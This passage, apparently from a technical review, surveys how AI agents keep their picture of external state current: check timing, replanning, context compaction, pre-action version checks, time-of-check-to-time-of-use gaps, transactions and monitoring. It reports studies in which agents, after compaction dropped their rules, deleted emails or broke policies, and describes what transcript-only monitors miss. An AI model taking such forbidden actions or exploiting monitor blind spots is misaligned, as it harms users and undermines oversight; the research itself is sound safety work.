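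An agent makes some checks because it must carry out an instruction later, such as releasing an order once it passes inspection. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple scorer to predict which checks would improve the agent's current decision. In simulated weeks with a generous limit, the agent did practically as well as one that made every relevant check, while making 42% to 54% fewer checks.

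When limited to 10 or 21 checks for the whole week, a second version learned to save some for later. A fixed schedule needed 3.5 to 4.7 times as many checks to do as well, and a schedule built around deadlines needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many. Learning to save checks brought no further benefit when the limit was 31 or more, so planning ahead helps mainly when checks are very scarce.

### How often to reconsider a plan

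After checking the world, an agent must also decide whether to replan. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this decision in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated robot world that Pollack and Ringuette designed for such experiments (*Introducing The Tileworld*, 1990). Holes appeared and disappeared on a grid, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points the agent won.

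"Bold" agents finished a whole plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered at every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they dropped hopeless plans and noticed new opportunities.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found a similar trade-off with a language model, Llama-3.3-70B. In a survival game and a graph-search task, the model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned at every step or never. Unlike Tileworld, these environments pause while the agent thinks, so lost time can't explain why constant planning hurt performance. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the harm to the agent switching between goals and retracing its steps. A faster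 model would not necessarily avoid this problem.

Other results are mixed. In *PilotRL* (2025), replanning every five steps instead of at every step lowered a small model's success rate by about 15%, but the researchers had trained that model to replan at every step, which favors frequent planning. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on well-defined data tasks, an agent that planned everything first and replanned only when necessary was as accurate as one that planned step by step. According to a survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), this approach uses two to three times fewer tokens. Such tasks probably contain few surprises, so they are weak evidence about how often to replan in a repository that colleagues edit all day. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, where new results did arrive during the work, telling agents to replan after each one helped only slightly.

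An agent can also replan when the world changes. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), the runtime measures how much the current state differs from the state at planning time and requests a new plan when the difference passes a threshold.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, apply this idea to observation. Agents that operate a computer usually take a screenshot, act and then wait for a fixed time (0 to 10 seconds in the official scripts of the OSWorld benchmark). Their system, NightWatch, adds a small model that watches the screen continuously. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog box appears, cancel a click if the button has disappeared, or wake the agent as soon as a page has loaded. On 100 OSWorld tasks, this cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate (68.0% against 66.3%). On 49 web tasks with changing pages,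 success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of about two tasks. This approach depends on changes appearing on a screen that a small model can watch. The release agent can't watch the main branch this way, so it still has to decide when to check unless the repository notifies it of changes.

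## How can the observations in an agent's context be kept current?

Checking again helps most if the new result replaces the old one. A runtime like Codex keeps old tool results in the context, so if an agent checks the main branch twice and gets "41" and then "42", the model sees both and has to use the right one. A runtime can instead correct or remove the old result, or the agent can keep a separate description of the current world and act on that. Compaction makes both approaches harder because it replaces observations with a summary that usually has no link to their sources.

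### Linking observations to their sources

Liu and colleagues designed Concord to treat tool results like the cached copies of data that a processor keeps close at hand. A cached copy has to change or disappear when the original changes. Concord does this in three steps:

1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the version of that source, the part the agent read and the result's position in the context.
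2. When a source changes, Concord looks up every observation taken from it, including those of other agents, and marks the ones the change affects.
3. Concord then replaces the old text with the current text, adds a warning, leaves the text out of future prompts or makes the agent read the source again. The people who set it up choose the policy.

An observation can stay current after a change outside the part the agent read. If an agent reads lines 1 to 40 of a settings file and a colleague then edits line 200, rereading lines 1 to 40 would return the same text. Concord therefore checks whether the edit overlaps with the recorded lines, so that an agent in a busy repository doesn't keep rereading text that hasn't changed. If a colleague inserts two lines at the top, the passage moves to lines 3 to 42, and Concord tries to find it there.

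The rule keeps only the observation accurate. If line 200 sets a value that the code in lines 1 to 40 uses, the agent may be wrong about what that code does even though everything it read is still accurate.

In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, Concord patches the old text in place if the edit is small. For example, an edit to a 20-token passage counts as small if it changes at most four tokens and leaves the length the same. After a larger edit, Concord removes the passage and tells the agent to reread the file. Patching in place makes the run harder to review later, because the context no longer shows what the agent had read when it made a decision. A runtime that patches in place should therefore keep the original text in a log.

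### A file that changes after the agent reads it

The test, ConcordBench-Pioneer, has 40 questions that each require facts from several documents. Before each run, the researchers altered at least one relevant fact, such as a year or a name. After the agent read the altered passage, the test restored the original, and the agent had to answer according to the restored files.

Liu and colleagues compared Concord with three alternatives: giving the agent no help, only alerting it that a file had been modified, and requiring it to use a tool that showed the differences before it could answer. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40, with the total tokens for all 40 tasks in brackets. In the last row, the files never changed.

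| Handling | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 (590,000) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Bare alert | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Required look at the differences | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Concord | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |
| No change to the files | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |

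The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs in which it did so, but in only 6 of the other 22. In 14 of those 22, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer. Concord does better because the old text is no longer in the context for the agent to repeat.

Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than requiring the agent to look at the differences, though the cost savings could be smaller. Patching the middle of the context prevents the provider from reusing some earlier computation, which adds a cost that token counts don't include.

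The test covers only local files and question answering, and the agent had no shell and changed nothing itself. With 40 tasks per model, even a model with a perfect score could have a true failure rate of around 7%. The restored facts were also the real ones, so a model could sometimes have known the right answer from training, which would inflate the scores without help.

Most importantly, Concord was able to detect every change. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's edit to the same file in an ordinary text editor. Commit 42 in the release example is on a remote server, so Concord would need a notification from that server or would have to check it repeatedly, at an interval somebody still has to choose. Even if Concord replaced 41 with 42, it would leave the conclusion "the release may be published" unchanged.

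### A separate description of the world

An agent with perfectly fresh observations still has to work out from them what the world is like now. PoS (Progression of States), by Luo and colleagues, makes the agent write this down and choose its actions from the written description. At step t the description is:

> Bₜ = (Wₜ, G, Eₜ, Aₜ)

W describes the current state of the things relevant to the task and their relationships. Each entry has a confidence level and a source. G is the goal, E lists what the agent still needs to find out, and A lists what it still needs to achieve. For the release agent, W might contain "main is at commit 42" and "the tests passed on commit 41", E might contain "do the tests pass on commit 42?", and A might contain "publish the release". The agent works on one open item at a time.

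After each action, the agent drafts an update to the description. A second model call, the Belief Sentinel, checks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, or that contradict the latest observation or earlier evidence. The agent then revises its draft. Because the agent and the Sentinel use the same model, they may make some of the same mistakes.

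PoS also checks whether the agent is stuck. Over a window of recent steps, it calculates a health score:

> H = 1 − max(P_E, P_A) × max(S, R)

P_E and P_A are the shares of open items in each list that have stayed open throughout the window. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the world returns to an earlier state. Suppose the release agent keeps trying to upload the release, and the server rejects every attempt. Its one remaining item stays open (P_A = 1) and no step makes progress (S = 1), so H is 0.

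When H falls to a set threshold, PoS adds an instruction that depends on how the agent is stuck. If nothing is changing, the agent must stop repeating the failed action. If it is in a loop, it must break out. If it is changing things that don't matter, it must return to the open item. The instruction also requires either new evidence or a real change in the world, depending on which kind of item is stuck.

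The table compares PoS with the best of five other methods, one of which shows the model the full history. In each pair, the first figure is for the best alternative and the second is for PoS.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 72% / 89% | 92% / 94% | 96% / 97% |
| LOCA-Bench (office and data tasks) | 53% / 56% | 71% / 74% | 66% / 71% |
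| RCA-100 (finding the cause of a software failure) | 28% / 39% | 42% / 51% | 41% / 50% |
| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | 42% / 45% | 52% / 55% | 47% / 52% |

PoS scored highest in all twelve comparisons. On LOCA-Bench, its lead grew to 11 to 16 percentage points in the longest environments (256,000 tokens).

Writing down a belief isn't enough by itself. Without the consistency check, PoS did about as well as the full history on LOCA-Bench with Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3, and slightly worse with Kimi-K3. On ClinDiag, the check changed scores by less than one point. Removing the diagnosis of stuck agents lowered scores on every benchmark, including by 5 to 7 points on RCA-100.

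PoS needs many more tokens to achieve these gains. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, it used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as using the full history. The agent itself used a fifth fewer tokens, but maintaining and checking the description used far more than this saved. A useful comparison would give the plain agent five attempts and a way to choose among them.

These results are also only indirect evidence about outdated beliefs, because the paper doesn't describe anyone other than the agent changing these environments during a task. PoS updates its description from what the agent observes. If the agent didn't see commit 42, the description would still contain "main is at commit 41", and the Sentinel would detect no contradiction.

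### What a summary loses

Compaction can make some observations fresher. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, after each compaction the agent rereads up to five files, the most recently changed of those it has read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its name. It keeps other observations only to the extent that the compaction summary mentions them. If the summary lists main at commit 41 and the branch has since moved, rereading five files won't correct the error.

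Summaries easily lose dates. In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 summarize parts of long conversations. One speaker had gone to a support group "last night — 7 May" and talked for ten minutes. The summary mentioned the visit but left out the date and how long the speaker talked. Only 3.1% of time expressions survived word for word. After Kyrkewood added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to preserve them, 62.4% survived, and accuracy on questions about time rose from 15.6% to 47.0%.

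The summaries rarely kept names (8.0%) or events (5.0%) word for word either, so the 3.1% figure for dates isn't enough to show that dates suffer most. The answers are better evidence, since the same summaries gave 45.9% accuracy on questions about single facts. The added sentence also requires the model to keep phrases like "last Tuesday", which will mislead an agent that reads the summary a week later. A runtime should convert such phrases to dates.

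Summaries also drop **sources**, so the agent can't tell what it observed from what the summarizing model inferred. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from runs in simulated apps and looked for each entry's source in the tool results or the previous summary. They found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers and 67.7% of open to-do items. These shares are upper limits, because the model judging the entries tended to miss real sources.

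Some to-do items without a source distort the task, though others are sensible. In one run, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to an instruction to send Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those Leslie hadn't asked for. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and the tool results supported only four of these entries. The agent presumably follows summary entries in successful runs too, so this doesn't prove that the summaries caused all 29 failures.

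Min and Chen's remedy is to delete, after each compaction, any entries that have no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9% across two benchmarks and two models. Deleting them once wouldn't be enough, because the summarizing model wrote about four new unsupported plans or decisions at each compaction.

A wrong summary is also hard to detect afterward. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), the agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another untouched, but the summary included an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere". The agent's later steps will all fit the summary, so they can't reveal the error, and any check has to compare the summary with the original context.

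### Keeping instructions out of the summary

Estimates of how often summaries drop standing instructions differ widely. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. The summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* found that summaries and other shortened contexts kept only 17% of instructions on average. Its test mostly placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, where it is probably easier to lose than in a focused session.

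What a summary keeps also depends on which model writes it. In Salle and colleagues' test with three rules against cheating, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, even though the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints to keep. The omissions don't show up in task scores, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however often their contexts were compacted.

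Losing an instruction often changes what the agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* includes an experiment modelled on Summer Yue's inbox, in which an older open model, gpt-oss-120b, was instructed to suggest deletions but not act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterward. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it had not.

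Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern with seven models and rules such as "never email anyone outside the company". Agents never broke a rule they could see in full, but they broke rules in 30% of runs after compaction. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it hadn't. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so rules would probably survive more often in ordinary use. When Chen paired different summarizing and acting models, the summarizing model mattered more. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

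The simplest remedy is to keep the instructions outside the text that the model summarizes. Chen's runtime copied the rule (about 47 tokens) back into the context after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% with all seven models, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Putting rules in a system message that the runtime never summarizes prevented violations equally well. Claude Code also reloads the instruction file in a project's main folder after compaction, but rules attached to particular files or subfolders are summarized with everything else.

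This works only if somebody has identified the instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes a small model that reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the runtime attaches to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of instructions, and agents then complied in 93% to 96% of tests. But the model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent finds in a document.

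Saving the full history to a file seems a weaker safeguard. It didn't improve task scores in Salle and colleagues' tests, and an agent that has lost a rule from its context has little reason to search the file for it.

Instructions on such a list can go out of date too. If the user first tells the release agent to ask before publishing and later writes "go ahead without me", the list has to show that the second message replaces the first. The method in *Lost in Context Compaction* only adds entries, so both instructions would stay on the list. An agent that follows the older one will ask an unnecessary question, which is usually a much smaller mistake than publishing without permission.

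## What should be checked just before an action?

Even an agent with a fully current context acts slightly after it last looked, and a fact can change in between. Before an irreversible step, the agent should check the facts the step depends on. Databases have had a similar problem for decades, and most of the 2026 systems for agents build on the database solution.

### Refusing to commit if anything has changed

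Suppose two clerks open the same customer record, and each edits it according to what they saw. If the database saves both edits, the second can overwrite the first. A lock prevents this by keeping the second clerk out until the first has finished. Under optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, nobody has to wait. The database notes the version of every item a clerk reads and keeps the edits private until the clerk is ready to save, or "commit", them. If R is the set of items the clerk read, the rule is:

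> commit only if version_now(x) = version_read(x) for every x in R

If any version has changed, the database discards the edits and the clerk starts again from the new record.

The release agent can follow the same rule. In hour 1 it records that it read main at commit 41. In hour 8 it reads main again and publishes only if it is still at commit 41. Main is now at commit 42, so the agent has to run the tests again. The rule applies whatever commit 42 contains, so the agent has to rerun the tests even for a spelling correction.

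Locks suit agents badly because agents take a long time between reading and writing. If the release agent locked main in hour 1, its colleagues couldn't commit anything all day. Locking only during each tool call doesn't help. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents working on the same shop order, some to cancel it and others to change its address. With a lock around each call, an average of 3.0 conflicting changes per run went through, the same as with no lock, because another agent could change the order between one agent's read and its write. Optimistic checking let no conflicts through, but it rejected an average of three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Agents have to redo rejected work, so optimistic checking works best when conflicts are rare.

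It also works only if R is complete. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately used too narrow a description of what each tool call touched, their own, more elaborate system let through 66 violations in 200 trials.

### A current fact and an old plan

In the shipping example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, the agent that shipped the cancelled order had read the latest requirement, so checking what it had read would not have caught the error. The check has to cover what the planning agent had read.

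Chen and colleagues built PlanFence to do this. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches links to the exact versions of the inputs it gave the model, so the model doesn't have to report what it used. Before a protected action, PlanFence follows these links, asks the owner of each relevant input for the current version (H), and compares it with the version behind the plan (F) and the version the acting agent holds (C). For the release, the possible results include:

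| F (plan) | C (agent) | H (owner) | PlanFence's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | 41 | 41 | Lets the agent publish |
| 41 | 42 | 42 | Requests a new plan |
| 41 | 41 | 42 | Fetches 42 and requests a new plan |
| 42 | 41 | 42 | Fetches 42 and requests a new plan |
| No link | 42 | 42 | Blocks the release |

The fourth response is cautious because the plan is already based on commit 42. PlanFence lets the agent replan once, then compares the versions again and blocks the action if they still don't match.

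Chen and colleagues used S-Bus, an existing checker that records what each agent session reads, to test how much a plan's links to the versions it was based on matter. When the same session made the plan and acted on it, S-Bus detected all 30 changes to the requirement. When a second agent inherited the plan and read only the new requirement, S-Bus detected none of the 30. It detected all 30 once the researchers also supplied the versions behind the plan. PlanFence, which gets those versions from the plan's links, detected 29, and the remaining trial failed during start-up.

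Agents sometimes notice an outdated plan without help. In 25 of 30 runs with no check, the agent had both the new requirement and a plan based on the old one. It acted correctly in 10 of those runs and followed the outdated plan in the other 15. The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is far from the strongest available.

The paper's main comparison of live agents makes the problem look worse than this. Agents that only refreshed their facts completed 0 of 30 tasks, and agents with PlanFence completed all 30, but the first group refreshed after choosing an action. In a later control, agents refreshed before choosing, and 28 of 30 chose the right action. All 30 tasks still failed, because a later auditing agent still had the old requirement and issued a wrong correction. PlanFence also passes the checked inputs to the auditor.

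### When the facts keep changing

One new plan may not be enough, because the input can change again while the agent is planning. By the earlier formula for random changes, the chance that it stays the same is e^(−λδ), with λ changes per second and δ seconds of planning. Chen and colleagues simulated such changes, and their results are close to this formula:

| Planning time | Changes per second | Chance of no change | Actions completed with PlanFence |
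| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 0.25 | 78% | 22 of 30 |
| 1 s | 1 | 37% | 9 of 30 |
| 1 s | 2 | 14% | 4 of 30 |
| 2 s | 0.25 | 61% | 16 of 30 |
| 2 s | 1 | 14% | 4 of 30 |
| 2 s | 2 | 2% | 0 of 30 |

PlanFence blocked nearly all the other actions. When only unrelated data changed, at two changes per second, it let all 30 through.

The same arithmetic applies to the release agent, though it works more slowly. If its tests take an hour and colleagues commit every half hour on average, main will stay unchanged throughout a test run only 14% of the time. Blocking the release whenever main changes is safe, but the release may never go out, and retrying improves the odds only slowly. To keep the premise from changing, the team could instead stop commits for an hour or agree to ship commit 42 whatever else reaches main.

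A runtime could also notify every agent of every change as it happens, which would speed up the check before an action. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches with five agents on a simulated mobile network. The table shows the delay before each action.

| Updates per action | Announce every change | Check before acting (PlanFence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms |
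| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms |

Announcing changes to the agent takes less time than checking before each action when there is up to about one update per action, while checking takes less time at four or more. An agent that publishes once a day from a busy branch should therefore clearly check. In a run that lasts hours, though, a fraction of a second hardly matters, and reliability is a better reason to choose between them. When the researchers announced changes half as often to save time, 42 of 330 actions went ahead on outdated plans.

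### Finding the record behind an action

PlanFence needs an application that records the inputs to each plan. Many coding agents only have a store of notes from earlier work, and nobody knows which notes led to a given action. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of this in 100 real coding sessions. A model picked out 60 possible failure chains, in which an agent kept using an earlier fact despite evidence against it and something visibly went wrong. After a check of the cited messages and their order, 40 remained.

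These are candidates, since nobody reran the sessions with the correct fact to see whether the failure would disappear. The audit suggests that the problem is fairly common in ordinary work, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the sessions come mainly from one family of agents and one session could contain several chains.

StateWise looks for the responsible record by experiment. In one example, an agent's notes say that a branch is unprotected, which was true when the agent wrote them. The agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's history. StateWise then takes four steps:

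1. It removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the model plan again with everything else the same. Without the note about protection, the model proposes something else, so the note matters.
2. It checks the note. A program can look up the branch's protection without changing anything. For something only the developer knows, such as which of two designs they prefer, StateWise asks a specific question.
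3. It stores the correction, along with the old value, the evidence and the scope in which the correction applies.
4. The agent plans again, and a separate check compares the new action with the corrected records and the safety rules. If an important record is still uncertain, the agent stops.

Here the lookup shows that the branch is now protected, so the agent opens a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review) instead.

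The main test has 150 coding cases, of which 125 require the agent to act and 25 require it to stop. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol. One important record was correct, corrupted or missing.

| Record | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent then often lacked the information to finish the task. StateWise did better than the same agent with a correct record, so repairing the record can't fully explain its gain. Corrupting the record lowered performance by 42 percentage points, while StateWise raised it by 54.6. The other 12.6 points or so presumably come from the extra verification and the final check, which might help any agent.

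Simpler remedies did much worse than StateWise. When a simulated developer had to approve each action, the agent took no unsafe actions but got only 36.0% of cases right. In a second set of 150 cases, the agent was told to refresh relevant information. It did so in 105 cases but got only 42.0% of the 150 right, compared with 88.7% with StateWise. It often didn't refresh the fact that mattered, or didn't change its plan afterward.

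Storing the correction also helps with later work, because blocking a bad action without fixing the record leaves the next task with the same problem. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace after each task and kept only the stored records. Agents with StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents with the uncorrected record.

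Each of these tests corrupted a single record. If two notes both list the branch as unprotected, removing either one may leave the action unchanged, so both will look unimportant. StateWise reduces this risk by also checking some records that have a strong link to the action but an unclear effect on it. Another weakness is that a model can produce a different plan by chance when rerun. Tether avoids these reruns by recording dependencies in advance, but it misses some dependencies. A combined system could use the recorded dependencies first and run tests like these only before the most dangerous actions.

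### The gap between check and use

All these checks finish before the action starts, so an input can still change before the action takes effect. This happened with one of the 252 actions PlanFence allowed in the tests with continuing changes, about 9 milliseconds after the agent received the owner's last answer.

Security researchers use the term "time-of-check to time-of-use" for a flaw in which something can change between a check and the action that relies on it. In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open a file, then opens whatever file has that name. If someone swaps the file in between, the program opens one that it never checked. The gap lasts a tiny fraction of a second in an ordinary program, but in an agent it can last as long as the model takes to generate its next action.

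A change during the gap doesn't always matter. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, write s_c for the state when the agent looks, s_u for the state when its action a takes effect, and Bind(a, s) for the thing or value that the action refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when:

> s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

For example, an agent has permission to buy a ticket for up to $600. It sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. This can happen without an attacker, but anyone who controls the page can also change the price on purpose, so checking a few seconds earlier that the page was genuine and harmless is not enough.

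Few researchers have studied this gap in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found only two about it. However, Rashidi traces several other problems to the same root cause: something is "checked once and trusted forever". A permission may outlast the subtask that needed it, or a user may approve a plugin once and never review it again.

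One of the two papers, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, presents TOCTOU-Bench. It has 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and in 56 of them the agent reads something that could change before a later step relies on it. The researchers tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
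- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own. It knew only the tools' descriptions and not what the user wanted.
- Joining two risky calls into one tool, so that the model doesn't stop to think between them, cut the gap in the messaging tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three, the share of flawed runs fell from 12% to 8%. That is a drop from about eight runs to about five over 66 tasks, which could be chance. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. But with a joined tool, the model can no longer interpret the first result before the tool continues, so somebody has to write the condition for going ahead into the tool.

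In the other paper, Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. All ten failed when a value such as a price changed, or a login code expired, while they were thinking. Seven also failed when the layout changed, such as when a pop-up covered the button they were about to click. The other three identify a button by its identity in the page's code, so they don't click whatever has moved to the same spot.

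Their defense watches the page for changes while the model thinks. Just before the action, it checks whether any changes were recorded and, if so, cancels the action and alerts the user. On the one agent framework they tested, the share of cases with a wrong action fell from 100% to 0%, with ten runs per case. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The defense added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

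These figures show that the agent stopped acting on outdated pages, not that it completed its tasks. For example, an agent that cancels its login when the code expires still hasn't logged in. The defense also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, so it could interrupt the user constantly on a page that changes often. Checking only the parts of the page that matter for the action would reduce the interruptions, but it could miss a change that matters.

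### Checking and acting in one step

The browser defense leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its check and the action, compared with perhaps 10 seconds of thinking. Another check would also leave a gap, because the page can change after any check that is separate from the action.

A short gap between the check and the action is usually good enough for accidental changes. If main changes once every 40 hours on average, the chance that it changes in a given second is about 1 in 144,000. A short gap also makes a deliberate attack hard, because the monitor would detect an earlier change and an attacker can't see when the model will finish thinking. But if an agent makes thousands of payments, or shares a record with many other agents, a change will eventually happen during even a short gap.

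Only an operation that checks and acts in one step closes it. The agent sends its condition along with the action, and the service that holds the data carries out both without letting any other change in between:

> publish commit 41 only if main is still at commit 41

Many services already let an agent make a change conditional on the current state. An agent can ask a database to update a row only if its version number is still 7, and a web request can specify the version to be replaced. If the condition is false, the service rejects the change, and the agent checks the current state and replans. Browsers have no general equivalent. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding one, or letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page while it clicks.

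A condition works only if the same service controls both the fact and the action. The release agent may have to read main on one server and publish the package on another, and the second server can't guarantee that main won't change. PlanFence has a related limit when an action depends on several inputs, because one owner's data can change while PlanFence is still checking the next owner's.

When no operation combines the check with the action, the agent's runtime can run the final check in ordinary code immediately before acting, without calling the model in between. It can use a reference that doesn't change, such as "commit 41" instead of "the latest commit". This guarantees that the agent ships what it tested, though not that the team still wants it. The runtime can also lock the branch for a few seconds. If none of this is possible, the agent can make the step easier to undo, for instance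 by releasing to a few customers first, and then check main again. If it can do none of these things for a large payment, it should probably leave the payment to a person.

### Transactions for agents

Some actions should take effect together or not at all. For example, a travel agent that has booked a flight and a hotel shouldn't send the confirmation email if the flight booking then fails. Databases group such operations into transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole sequence of steps. The sequence commits only if it meets the task's conditions and follows fixed rules. Otherwise, the system reverses the steps or compensates for them, for example by cancelling a booking.

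Compensation doesn't work for an email that someone has already read. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore handles actions according to whether it can undo them. It makes a hotel booking at once and cancels it if the transaction fails, but it holds an email until the transaction commits. Atomix also records what the agent read, and cancels the transaction if an earlier transaction changes any of it.

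In one test, the agent tried to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or a fact had changed. With compensation alone, 400 were sent, and with Atomix none were. In a matching test with 500 valid emails, Atomix sent them all. But when the researchers labelled the email tool incorrectly, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent, so the protection depends on people labelling every tool correctly.

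Much of the benefit seems to come from simply checking whether facts have changed. In a test that combined competing agents, injected faults and irreversible messages, Atomix completed 84% of runs cleanly at the lower fault rate and 65% at the higher one. Optimistic checking with retries did about as well (82% and 62%). When Mohammadi and colleagues removed Atomix's rule about changed facts, its clean completion rates fell to 65% and 25%.

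*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds back the effects of an entire task. File changes go into a private copy, and messages wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's current wishes, the agent's current permissions and the current policy. If someone withdrew a permission in hour 5, that would count against an action the agent prepared in hour 2. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while adaptations of existing defenses stopped 14. The paper's examples mostly concern leaked secrets and unsafe edits, so the results are only indirect evidence about outdated facts.

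Holding everything until the end suits short tasks better than long ones. In a long task, others must wait longer to use work that is still in a private copy, and the facts behind the first step have more time to change. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend one transaction for each phase of the work, in which the agent reads, plans and writes. The release agent, for example, could prepare the notes in one transaction, then reread main, confirm the tests and publish in another.

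Transactions can also miss changes, because Atomix tracks only those that go through it. A colleague who adds commit 42 from their own computer bypasses Atomix, so the release transaction would commit unless somebody had added a check of main just before it. And if a transaction has to send two emails through different services, the first can go out and the second fail. Atomix can then only record what happened and notify a person.

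Holding actions back can create a false belief. When the agent sends an email through Atomix, it gets a reply that the email is queued. If the agent reads this as "sent" and the transaction later fails, its notes will wrongly record the email as sent. The runtime should report each transaction's outcome to the agent, and the agent should treat a queued action as unfinished until then.

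## What can monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

A check before an action protects only the steps marked for checking, while a monitor watches the whole run and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. The monitor can be a program, another language model or a person, and what it catches depends mainly on what it can see.

One monitor may read only the transcript, which records what the agent read, wrote and did. Another may also receive changes from the sources, such as new commits from the repository, and a third may inspect the result of each action directly. The table compares these kinds of access on two mishaps from the release example.

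| The monitor | A colleague adds commit 42 in hour 5 | The server rejects the new version number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads only the transcript | No alarm, because every step fits "main is at commit 41" | Alarm only if the server's reply shows the rejection |
| Also receives changes | Alarm in hour 5 | Alarm only if it expects news of a change and none comes |
| Inspects each result | No alarm unless an inspection happens to include main | Alarm right after the step |

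Inspecting results doesn't replace receiving changes. After the agent publishes, an inspection would confirm that commit 41 is public, just as the agent intended.

### Reading only the transcript

A monitor that reads only the transcript has the same outdated evidence as the agent. If the agent last checked the main branch seven hours ago, the monitor can flag that check as old and trigger a new one, but it can't detect from the transcript that the branch has changed since.

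Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured how far an agent's overall picture can be wrong while its steps still look sensible. The study, released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, covers seven test environments, including customer service, household tasks in text and research questions. At each step, a fixed procedure infers from the log what the agent takes the situation to be, including its progress, its beliefs and its plan. Another procedure builds the true state from the benchmark's records. The weighted difference between the two is the error e, and F = 1 − e is the agent's fidelity. L is 1 if the current action is valid and 0 if it isn't. The "local–global gap" is:

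> Δ = L − F

On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the gap was largest (0.857) at steps where the agent drew an intermediate conclusion. Average fidelity at those steps was at most 0.143, since L can't exceed 1. The gap was 0.62 to 0.68 on airline service tasks. A monitor that approved every valid action would have approved most of these steps.

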